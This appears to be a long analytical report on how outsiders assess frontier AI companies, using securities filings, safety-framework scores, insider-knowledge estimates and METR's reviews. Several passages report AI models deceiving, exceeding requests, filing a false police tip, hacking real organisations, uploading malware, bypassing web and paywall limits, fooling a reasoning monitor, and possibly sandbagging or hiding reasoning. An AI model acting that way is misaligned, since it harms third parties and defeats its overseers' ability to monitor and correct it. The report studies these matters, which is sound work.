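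The May figure is about 3.6 times the 2025 average. If spending on searches had doubled, the number of flaws found per dollar would have been about 1.8 times as high, and Mythos Preview would look like a real advance. If spending had risen tenfold, the number found per dollar would have fallen to about a third, though that would not prove the model was worse, since returns might fall as the easy flaws run out. Epoch AI did not have the spending figures, so it could not say how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

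Other evidence suggested that earlier models were already good at finding software vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a startup, said that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concluded that the advantage of Mythos Preview probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

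Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. A company choosing how fast to repair its software should speed up either way, since more flaws are being found and a model can now exploit them. A government deciding whether to restrict only the newest models has more reason to want the spending data, because if older models can find most of the same flaws, restricting Mythos Preview alone would do less to keep those flaws from attackers. The government could ask for a narrow comparison, such as how many flaws the old and new models each find in the same code for the same money.

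The review shows how much outsiders can do with public material, but much of that material came from people with privileged access. AISI, Anthropic's partners and some of the test developers had used the model. If they had published nothing, Epoch AI would have had little to review beyond Anthropic's own account.

### What Anthropic's securities filings revealed

Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that includes audited accounts. They can be liable for false statements in it, so investors and everyone else have some protection against exaggeration. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially in June 2026, and the public could read the S-1 in late October.

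*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the loss came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more expensive on paper as Anthropic became more valuable. Anthropic's cash flow over the same six months was positive by $3.9 billion.

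The filing also contains evidence about risk. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Before the filing, an assessor worried about automated AI research would have had to piece that plan together from essays and interviews. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to bear costs for safety in the filing. Investors were the main readers, so an assessor should not take the filing's tone as the company's full view.

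One company's filing can reveal another's business arrangements, including who rents a data centre. Epoch AI's methods can measure a data centre without revealing its tenant, because photographs of the roof would look the same whoever rented it. In May 2026, SpaceX's S-1 disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at Colossus and Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

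### Estimates that disclosures later tested

The S-1 also made it possible to check what outsiders had believed about Anthropic. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* had reconstructed the company's accounts from press reports, with revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter and a projected $10.9 billion in the second. The total of $15.7 billion was about 4% below the true figure.

This result supports relying on leaks more than on outside estimation, because the first-quarter number came from figures that Anthropic had shared with investors and *The Wall Street Journal* had obtained. The press was passing on semi-public information. The same reports mentioned a projected second-quarter operating profit of $559 million, which The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* put at 5% of revenue. Anthropic had warned investors that it might not stay profitable, and Sacra, a research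 firm, reports an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of the year.

Adding up public announcements worked much less well. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which used no press reports, found computing commitments of more than $180 billion. Mowshowitz puts the total in the S-1 at roughly $800 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives a headline figure of $441 billion, presumably because Tully and Mowshowitz count different obligations. Anthropic may have signed some of the contracts after AllMind calculated its total, but the announcements had probably left out a great deal.

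| Quantity | Public estimate | Figure to compare | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity, Google building in Omaha | 210.5 MW | About 212 MW, from a permit | Under 1% low |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $15.7 billion | $16.3 billion, from the S-1 | 4% low |
| Anthropic's spending commitments | Over $180 billion | $441 billion or about $800 billion, from reports on the S-1 | Up to 59% or 78% low |
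| Colossus 2's computing power in 2026 | 1.4 million H100-equivalents | About 1.1 million, Epoch AI's November estimate | Over 20% high |

The last row compares an earlier Epoch AI forecast with Epoch AI's later estimate, so it tests the forecast of how fast SpaceX would build, not the method of measuring. SpaceX has since given a figure of its own, but it can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's estimate, because it covers chips at two sites and the chips differ in power. robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes a revised filing that puts the capacity Anthropic rents at about 325,000 Nvidia chips, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates the Colossus 1 site alone at 276,000 H100-equivalents. Estimates of the computing used to train leading closed models are even harder to check, since developers seldom publish the true figure.

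An unverified estimate can be useful if the estimator works out how much the missing facts could change it. In June, PitchBook (2026) scored the quality of Anthropic's business at 8.2 out of 10 and warned that three of the five components depended on disclosures not yet made. It expected the score to be between 7.5 and 8.8 after the S-1. Even the low end of that range was above OpenAI's score of 4.8, so an investor choosing between the two on this measure did not need to wait for the filing.

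### Scoring what companies promise

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. Outside reviewers have scored these frameworks in several ways, and the scores depend heavily on what each reviewer counts.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which topics twelve companies' safety policies cover. Eight of the policies, for example, include conditions for halting a model's development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the same companies more strictly. It comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, and uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. METR found some form of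 accountability in all twelve policies, but seven of the companies scored zero in the SaferAI study for involving internal auditors.

The low scores partly reflect vague wording. A company that "may consider" pausing has promised very little, so Stelling and colleagues gave such phrases fewer marks than firm commitments. They also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, which suggests that the standard was demanding but most companies could do much better.

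The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying on published material such as system cards and on survey responses from five of the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Google DeepMind did clearly better than Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues had given Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. Meta's framework made more explicit promises, but the index also counted things like safety research.

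Neither ranking measures how safe a company is. Stelling and colleagues note that a careful company with a short policy may score below a careless one with a long policy. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful. Its index closed for evidence on 3 June 2026, ten weeks before Anthropic disclosed the serious lapse in its bioweapon filters, so the experts who gave Anthropic their highest overall grade could not have known about it.

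Published documents are much better evidence of what a company has said and whether it has changed its position. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. xAI had also promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. Anyone could establish these facts by comparing documents and dates.

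### Questions that public evidence cannot reach

Unreleased models are the clearest gap in the public evidence. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's Model 2 because the company chose to mention it, and they cannot test it. Satellite estimates of a company's computing power put only a loose upper limit on how much it could use to train a model. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but that figure does not show how many models OpenAI was training or how well they worked. States may know more about foreign developers from classified reporting.

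Training methods leave even fewer traces. Two companies with the same chips can get different results if one has a better technique, as early users of the Chinchilla scaling laws did. Tests of the finished model may show that it reasons openly about what it is doing, but not whether its training rewarded it for hiding anything. When METR assessed OpenAI's coding model, it had to list as an assumption that training had not done so.

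Internal use is also difficult to infer from financial accounts. Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. That spending covers more than serving customers. Outsiders cannot tell from the ratio how much computing went to research, or how much of that research the company's own models did.

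Undisclosed incidents are the hardest to estimate, because a company that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may have concealed them. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company had a serious incident in the past six months, and a 30% chance that it would have disclosed such an incident by now. If the company has disclosed nothing, the probability of an incident falls only to about 15%. If the chance of disclosure were 90%, it would fall to about 2%. The assessor therefore needs to know how reliably the company discloses incidents, but measuring that requires knowing which incidents it did not disclose.

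## What only company insiders know, and for how long

In May 2026 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that the private information an employee gets at a leading AI company is about as useful as hearing all other news 2.5 months early. The estimate comes from an essay on working inside AI companies that Shlegeris drafted and Anders edited. It is one person's guess, but more precise than most claims about what insiders know, and outsiders can compare it with known cases.

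### The crystal ball

Shlegeris says that if he only wanted to learn things that help AI go well, he would value the private information from a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic as much as knowing now everything he will know 2.5 months from now. The company staff he has asked gave a similar median answer.

The ball would show Shlegeris news and rumours about every company, while the job would mostly show him one company's secrets. Employees have to wait for news from rival companies, and companies also keep some projects from most of their own staff. Shlegeris thinks a technical job would close more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive. If months of advantage simply add up, even the chief executive is less than five months ahead of him.

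The value of n varies from person to person. Shlegeris talks to company researchers all the time. Those he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally let slip what seem to be important secrets. A journalist without such contacts would gain more from the job and less from each month of the ball, so their n would be larger. Shlegeris is not very sure of his own n, and it leaves out other benefits of working at a company, such as doing research with its newest models.

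### Safety training, capabilities and algorithms

Shlegeris considers three areas of inside knowledge. He thinks the most important is how companies make their models safe, followed by what the models can do, and then algorithms.

Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains models to behave well, what goes wrong and what staff do about it. The main example is character training, which gives a model a stable personality and values. Companies publish documents describing the behaviour they want, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, but very little about how they carry out the training. Those details could matter to someone worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, because they affect what goals the model learns and what it learns to hide. If a company never publishes the details, even an outsider who could see all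 future public information wouldn't learn them.

Employees also learn how far they can trust the people in charge, for example whether managers would make good decisions under pressure if a model turned out to be misaligned. Outsiders find this hard to judge, even though it isn't really secret, and knowing it about one company doesn't help much in judging another.

Capabilities come second because companies now tend to release models soon after testing them. Insiders can be surprised too. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies.

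Shlegeris ranks algorithms last partly because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though the developers of open models have less computing power and worse data. He would expect a larger gap if the leading companies had many important secret techniques. He acknowledges a weakness in this argument in a footnote. Developers probably trained many open models on the output of closed ones, so they may have copied the results without discovering the methods.

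He also thinks most algorithmic secrets have little to do with safety. In his view, none of the publicly known changes in model architecture since GPT-1, the 2018 predecessor of OpenAI's current models, matters for understanding alignment. He makes an exception for the method behind reasoning models, which uses rewards to train a model to reason in writing before it answers. He would still like to know whether rewarding good answers also changes the written reasoning, since a model might learn to leave out whatever looks bad.

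METR's assessment of OpenAI's coding model depended on a closely related assumption, that training had not pushed the model to hide its reasoning. An assessment's conclusion can therefore depend on a detail from the area that Shlegeris ranks lowest. His ranking is a sensible guide for choosing where to work, but an assessor informing a particular decision should start from the claims that the decision depends on.

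### How long outsiders waited

Buck and Anders give three examples of how long companies kept knowledge about their models to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adds more examples from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What insiders had first | When they had it | When outsiders got it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
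| A model as capable as ChatGPT, according to an Anthropic employee | May 2022 | November 2022, from OpenAI | 6 months |
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training | Release | About 7 months |
| Voice Engine, OpenAI's speech generator | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | Over a year |
| The method behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | November 2023 or earlier | September 2024 | At least 10 months |
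| Test results for Claude Mythos Preview | Start of internal deployment | April 2026 | About 1 month |

Stix and colleagues put the delay for GPT-4 at six months, probably because they count from when OpenAI's staff could use the model.

An outsider who could see 2.5 months into the future would have learned about GPT-4 about four and a half months after OpenAI finished pretraining it, and about o1 at least seven and a half months after OpenAI had the method. For these models, a job at OpenAI would have been far more informative than that foresight. For Mythos Preview, the foresight would have been more informative than a job at Anthropic, because the outsider would have seen the test results about six weeks before Anthropic started using the model.

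A rough calculation shows how publication delays could produce the 2.5-month lead. Suppose four companies matter equally and each withholds its news for ten months. An employee of one company learns a quarter of the news ten months early and the rest when everyone else does, so the average lead is 2.5 months. If each company waits only one month, as Anthropic did with the Mythos results, the average falls to about a week. Shlegeris made his estimate after Anthropic had published those results, when he believed that delays had become short. If he is right about both the lead and the delays, most of the employee's lead must come from things that companies never publish, which fits his decision to rank safety training first.

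Test results can also become public long before outsiders can check them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. The public knew about the result in August 2025 but would not be able to use the model for months. Outsiders could immediately update their forecasts of AI's mathematical ability, but they could not test whether the model was also good at hacking.

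Outsiders will miss more during the same delay when progress is faster. In August 2025, AI Frontiers reported METR's finding that the time horizon of AI models was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it grows by about 28% in 2.5 months. METR reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, at which rate the time horizon grows by about 62% in 2.5 months.

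### Whether inside knowledge changes people's minds

According to Buck and Anders, some employees have moderately changed their views on misalignment risk after learning how their company trains models and deals with alignment problems. Others say this private information made little difference to them.

These reports suggest that access can change an estimate but rarely overturns it. They are weak evidence, because they come from people Shlegeris happens to know, and he does not say how many there were or whether they became more or less worried. People who took a job at an AI company may also have been less worried to begin with. Pay and loyalty could then affect how they interpreted what they learned, and anyone alarmed by the private information might have left.

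Shlegeris would like someone to do a proper survey. The survey would be more informative if new employees wrote down their estimates before their first day and again six months later, since people are bad at remembering what they used to think. Outside researchers would have to do the same, because six months of public news would also change some minds.

### A cancelled release

On 28 September 2026, the public learned from *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the report later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back with them.

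OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Gangwar writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that people expected GPT-6.1 to be much better, especially at working without human help.

Someone who had seen the test results before the newspaper report would have judged the next release differently. The release was a minor update to a model already on sale, and it behaved worse than the original, though an outsider might reasonably have expected it to behave about as well. A business planning to give the new version access to its files in October would have wanted to know this, but it did not need to know in August, because it could not have used the model before the launch.

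The news also affects how much an outsider can infer from OpenAI's other models. The public usually sees only the models a company releases. Suppose a company trains ten models, finds serious deception in three and releases the other seven. Someone who studies only those seven will conclude that its training works every time, when it works 70% of the time. Hearing about a failure corrects this mistake. It also shows that the company's tests can stop a release, which would surprise an outsider who believed that commercial pressure always leads companies to release their models.

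### A false police tip

During a test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The test required the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false homicide tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after Claude submitted the tip, although Anthropic may not have known about it for all of that time. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, which showed that it had been marked as spam and never reached them.

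Earlier notice would therefore have made no difference to the murder case, but it could have changed a conclusion about how safely Anthropic tests its models. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. A misconfiguration had connected the exercises, all built by the same outside partner, to the internet. A reader in August could have concluded from this that Anthropic mainly needed to fix one partner's set-up. The police tip came from a test unrelated to hacking, so it would have been evidence of a wider problem.

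*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the wider problem public on 9 October and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If Anthropic had found the tip in July, it would have had a reason to do this more than two months earlier.

### What insiders themselves missed

The hacking incidents show that a company can hold evidence for months without knowing what it contains. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Two of the affected organisations said they had not noticed anything either.

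Anthropic's September assessment describes the search. Staff first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, they came across transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts with an automatic filter, which picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

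Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February, after the January incident. An employee with access to every internal report that month would not have learned of the incident, because nobody had written it up. If the company had searched its transcripts in time, it might have given the higher rating of "low" in February instead of August.

Insiders also had to correct their first explanation. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of a simulation. By September, the company thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite plenty of evidence against it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger signs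 that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it generally continued the attack until the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

The raw records may therefore be more useful to an assessor than the staff's account of them. An outsider who had interviewed Anthropic's researchers in early August would have heard the July explanation, which the company revised within weeks.

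### Models that stay inside the company

A company that cancels a model's release can still use the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as when it sells them, but outsiders cannot see how staff use an unreleased model.

Stix and colleagues argue that this will become a serious blind spot because companies will have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and a model that could do their work might be worth more to its developer than the income from selling access. Such a model could give a company with hundreds of researchers the equivalent of tens of millions. Rivals would benefit from it too, so the company would have a reason to deny them access and perhaps hide how good the model was. If the first company to build AI that surpasses people at most tasks can expect to win most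 of the market, it may be willing to give up sales for a long time. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, says that its only product will be a superintelligent system, which implies that the public will never use its earlier models.

The paper gives several reasons to expect internal models to be riskier than public ones. Developers may test them less before use, and may learn about dangerous abilities only when something goes wrong. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Companies also have weaker incentives to add safeguards to internal models, because safeguards often make a model less useful and failures that customers never see do less damage to a company's reputation.

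Internal models may also be able to do more damage. A coding model might read the code for the company's safety systems, write the code that trains its successor, and deploy that code faster than people can review it. If the model were scheming, it could pass its goals on to later models. Even if it did exactly what its developer wanted, a small group of people could gain enormous power before governments knew the technology existed.

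Stix and colleagues accept that much of this is speculative, because companies publish so little about internal deployment. Anthropic's disclosures since then support part of the argument. In the hacking incidents, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released models. According to Anthropic, the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The company's pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe. A new monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

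These were hacking tests, and evidence from everyday internal work is milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers both. It includes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool or bypassed a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. It also found no signs of scheming in the hacking incidents, in which the models stuck to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide their actions. The disclosures are therefore good evidence of weaker safeguards and unreliable monitoring inside a company, but not of models secretly pursuing their own goals.

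Internal models are also targets for theft. AI Frontiers points out that a foreign government trying to catch up with the leading companies would need to steal a model before its release. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Outsiders who judge the risk of theft by the strength of public models will underestimate what a thief could get.

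A delay before release can also reduce risk. AI Frontiers suggests using it as an "adaptation buffer", much as Anthropic did when it gave software defenders early access to Mythos Preview. The buffer helps only people who know about the model, so the company must tell at least some outsiders.

### Whether competition will force companies to release

Competition is the main reason to doubt that the gap will widen soon. Buck and Anders think OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because it was well ahead, and that it probably couldn't now. A company that holds back a leading model may lose customers to a rival with one nearly as good. OpenAI's release schedule in September 2026 fits this view. It launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more GPT-6 models within weeks, according to Gangwar.

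OpenAI also decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra that month, and Anthropic had said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2. Competition evidently does not force companies to release every model. But neither case shows that a company was reserving its best model for research. OpenAI cited safety, and a company can have many reasons not to release a model.

The incentives depend on how much a model adds to research compared with sales. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If a new model would raise that by 10%, keeping it internal would cost the company about $270 million a month. That is a lot to give up if the model makes researchers slightly faster, but little if it saves months in a race that the company thinks will decide its future. The 10% is invented, and the real figure would depend on how good rivals' models were.

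Buck and Anders expect both effects, one after the other. In the near term, competition should shrink the employee's advantage. Once AI speeds up research enough for one company to pull clearly ahead, that company will feel less pressure to release its models, and its staff may stop gossiping. Decisions about safety could then become irreversible before the public hears about them. Buck thinks he currently knows enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions, but he doesn't expect that to last.

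Quick releases might not keep outsiders informed either. Companies increasingly sell finished products, such as coding agents, instead of direct access to a model, and customers who see only the finished work learn less about how the model behaves. New laws and pressure from employees could lead companies to disclose more, especially after a visible accident. California already requires companies to send the state regular reports on risks from their internal models.

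## What changed when outside reviewers saw the private evidence

METR's published reviews are better evidence about whether private information changes people's minds than anecdotes, which were all Buck and Anders had. METR has repeatedly judged AI risks with access to material the public could not see, and it usually lists this material and notes where its judgements depended on it. The reviews are the nearest thing to an experiment on the effects of access, but the same people saw both the public and the private evidence, so the comparison relies on their own account of what influenced them.

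In some cases METR graded the argument in a company's report on its model's risks. In others it tested the model and asked the company about it. When METR grades an argument, it calls an issue "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the main conclusion. Its reviews from October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026 contain no critical issues.

| Case | What outsiders could see | What METR also saw | Effect on supporting claims | Confidence and bottom line |
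|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The released model | Answers to a checklist | Test results less likely to be misleading | Low risk, with more confidence |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Most of Anthropic's report | Deleted passages, internal documents, answers to questions | Supported the claim about 4.1, weakened one about hidden reasoning | Low risk, with slightly less confidence |
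| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The released model | OpenAI's assurances | Supported METR's assumptions, but unverified | Low risk |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage, March 2026 | Nearly all of Anthropic's report | Five deleted passages, answers to over two dozen questions | Removed some doubts and added others | Very low risk, with deletions having little influence |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research, May 2026 | A summary of a staff survey | The survey questions, internal data | Corrected the survey result, gave some reassurance | Very low risk, but only with outside evidence |
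| Four companies' internal agents, May 2026 | System cards and research papers | Internal models and their reasoning | Allowed direct tests of internal models | Small rogue deployments plausible |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model's published results | Raw reasoning, incident reports, internal test scores | No robust time horizon | Could not fully automate AI research |
| Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 | OpenAI's disclosures | Agents' messages and reasoning | Revealed scale and motive | No overall rating |
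| Anthropic's July 2026 models, automated research, November 2026 | A redacted risk report | The full report, internal data, staff interviews | An early warning threshold may have been crossed | Low risk |

### Redacted facts that a judgement depended on

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report assessed sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 posed very little of this risk because it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic extended this conclusion to the newer Opus 4.1. METR agreed about both models in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

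Outsiders could read most of the evidence, including test results and observations of the model in use. METR considered only two of the deletions material redactions, meaning that their content affected its assessment. One was an estimate of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and it roughly indicates how far one model should be ahead of another. The other deletion concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

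Anthropic used the compute estimate to rule out a dramatic jump in capability. Even with access to private evidence, METR could not directly verify the estimate and had to take Anthropic's word for it. METR's judgement on Opus 4.1 also depended on redacted facts. As a partial substitute, outsiders could use the time horizons METR had published for both models to check whether performance had jumped, but not whether a change in training had altered the model's goals.

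At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the public version that it had shared the compute estimate and some details about Opus 4.1. Readers then knew that the evidence existed and that an outside group had found it sufficient, but they still could not judge the evidence for themselves.

The same kind of fact had the opposite effect five months later. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have acquired dangerous goals. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic privately described how the scale and training had changed between the two models. METR concluded from this and its own uncertain test results that the good behaviour of Opus 4.5 was not strong evidence about Opus 4.6. An outsider who assumed that a 0.1 increase in version number meant a small change would have agreed with METR about Opus 4.1 but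 not about Opus 4.6. METR classed the disagreement as minor, so it did not affect the overall conclusion.

### Answers that changed after a second question

During the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. The same worry about hidden reasoning arose with OpenAI's coding model.

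Anthropic first indicated that it had put only negligible training pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had read all of Anthropic's files at the start would still have reached the wrong conclusion, because Anthropic had not yet done the work needed to correct it.

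The correction was relevant to METR's main disagreement with the report. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be pursuing misaligned goals by something like instinct, without putting them into words. It considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, but the possibility slightly reduced its confidence in the overall conclusion. Anthropic later published information about the training pressure in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

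METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had done only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

A second correction concerned a survey. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none believed it could.

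The model's system card had already disclosed that five of the 16 first answered differently. Three thought the replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In private correspondence for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company revealed that one of them had never directly answered the question. The accurate count was therefore 15 people who put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one who did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

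Losing one answer out of 16 hardly changes the estimate. The survey form, which outsiders could not see, was a bigger problem because the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so fifteen such answers could have come from employees who all thought the chance was close to 50%. Employees were also told on the form that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the danger in or out, and were asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have encouraged reassuring answers.

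METR had another reason to distrust the survey. In its own randomised trial, reported in summer 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools were making them faster. If people misjudge how much AI helps with work they have just done, they may also misjudge what a new model could do with better tools in three months.

In both corrections, the private material showed that a public claim was weaker than it looked. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than its predecessors at carrying out a suspicious side task unnoticed when told to. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

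### Doubts that private answers removed

Much of the private information dealt with METR's objections. Before GPT-5's release, METR was concerned that its test results might be misleading, for instance if the model was deliberately underperforming. It used an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that this was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to the checklist then made METR more confident in both the test results and this check.

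The checklist mainly gave METR more reason to trust evidence it already had, and added less new evidence about the model. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, OpenAI gave similar assurances, and METR assumed they were true. Anthropic's first answer on training pressure suggests that such assurances should be relied on only so far, because a company can answer in good faith and still be wrong. METR discovered the error in that answer only because it asked for details.

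For Opus 4.6, METR asked Anthropic to clarify more than two dozen points. For example, it asked why the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and it dropped the point after Anthropic explained the cause. It also asked whether the model reasoned openly about cheating on impossible tasks, and Anthropic replied that the model generally did.

A more serious doubt was that some training tasks might have rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic had run an automated scan for such tasks. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the training tasks, but that staff had done a basic check and the unscanned tasks did not seem more worrying than the rest. After receiving this and other details, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

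These answers strengthened the supporting claims, but none could have changed the overall conclusion by itself, because METR had never rated any of the doubts as critical. Anthropic also added some of the missing explanation to its report, so readers who never saw the private exchange still benefited from it. When METR reviewed the revised version, it removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

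### When public experience counted for more

The five deleted passages in the Opus 4.6 report did not have a large influence on METR's conclusions. METR relied more on public experience with the model, and would have been less confident that the risk was very low if people had not already been using it for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic display of new abilities.

METR relied more on public evidence in its review of automated research. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the risk report. METR thought the survey was too weak and objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when AI could greatly accelerate research while people still chose its direction. It agreed that the risk was very low because neither its own tests nor months of public use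 had given any sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in a key field.

Anthropic had also given METR private data on how staff used the model, the model's scores on a capability index, and examples of its mistakes. METR found this meaningful evidence of lower risk but still needed the outside evidence to reach its conclusion. Without the risk report, an outsider could have reached the same conclusion from METR's published tests and the public record alone, probably with a little less confidence.

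A few quiet months are stronger evidence against some dangers than others. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research, and an 80% chance that one of its many users would have shown this publicly by now if it could. If nobody has, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, and the probability falls from 10% to about 2%. Suppose the assessor also thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has hidden goals and is waiting for a better opportunity to act on them. Such a model might have only a 20% chance of causing a visible incident in the same period, so the absence of one has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and the probability falls only to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why METR probably had better grounds for relying on public experience in its review of automated research than in its review of sabotage.

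Evidence from public use also comes too late to inform a decision about release. METR reviewed the reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 when both models were already on sale. If it had been asked whether to launch Opus 4.6, it would have had only the survey, the private data and perhaps some early tests, and by its own account it might not have agreed with Anthropic. A model that never leaves the company will have no public record to reassure reviewers.

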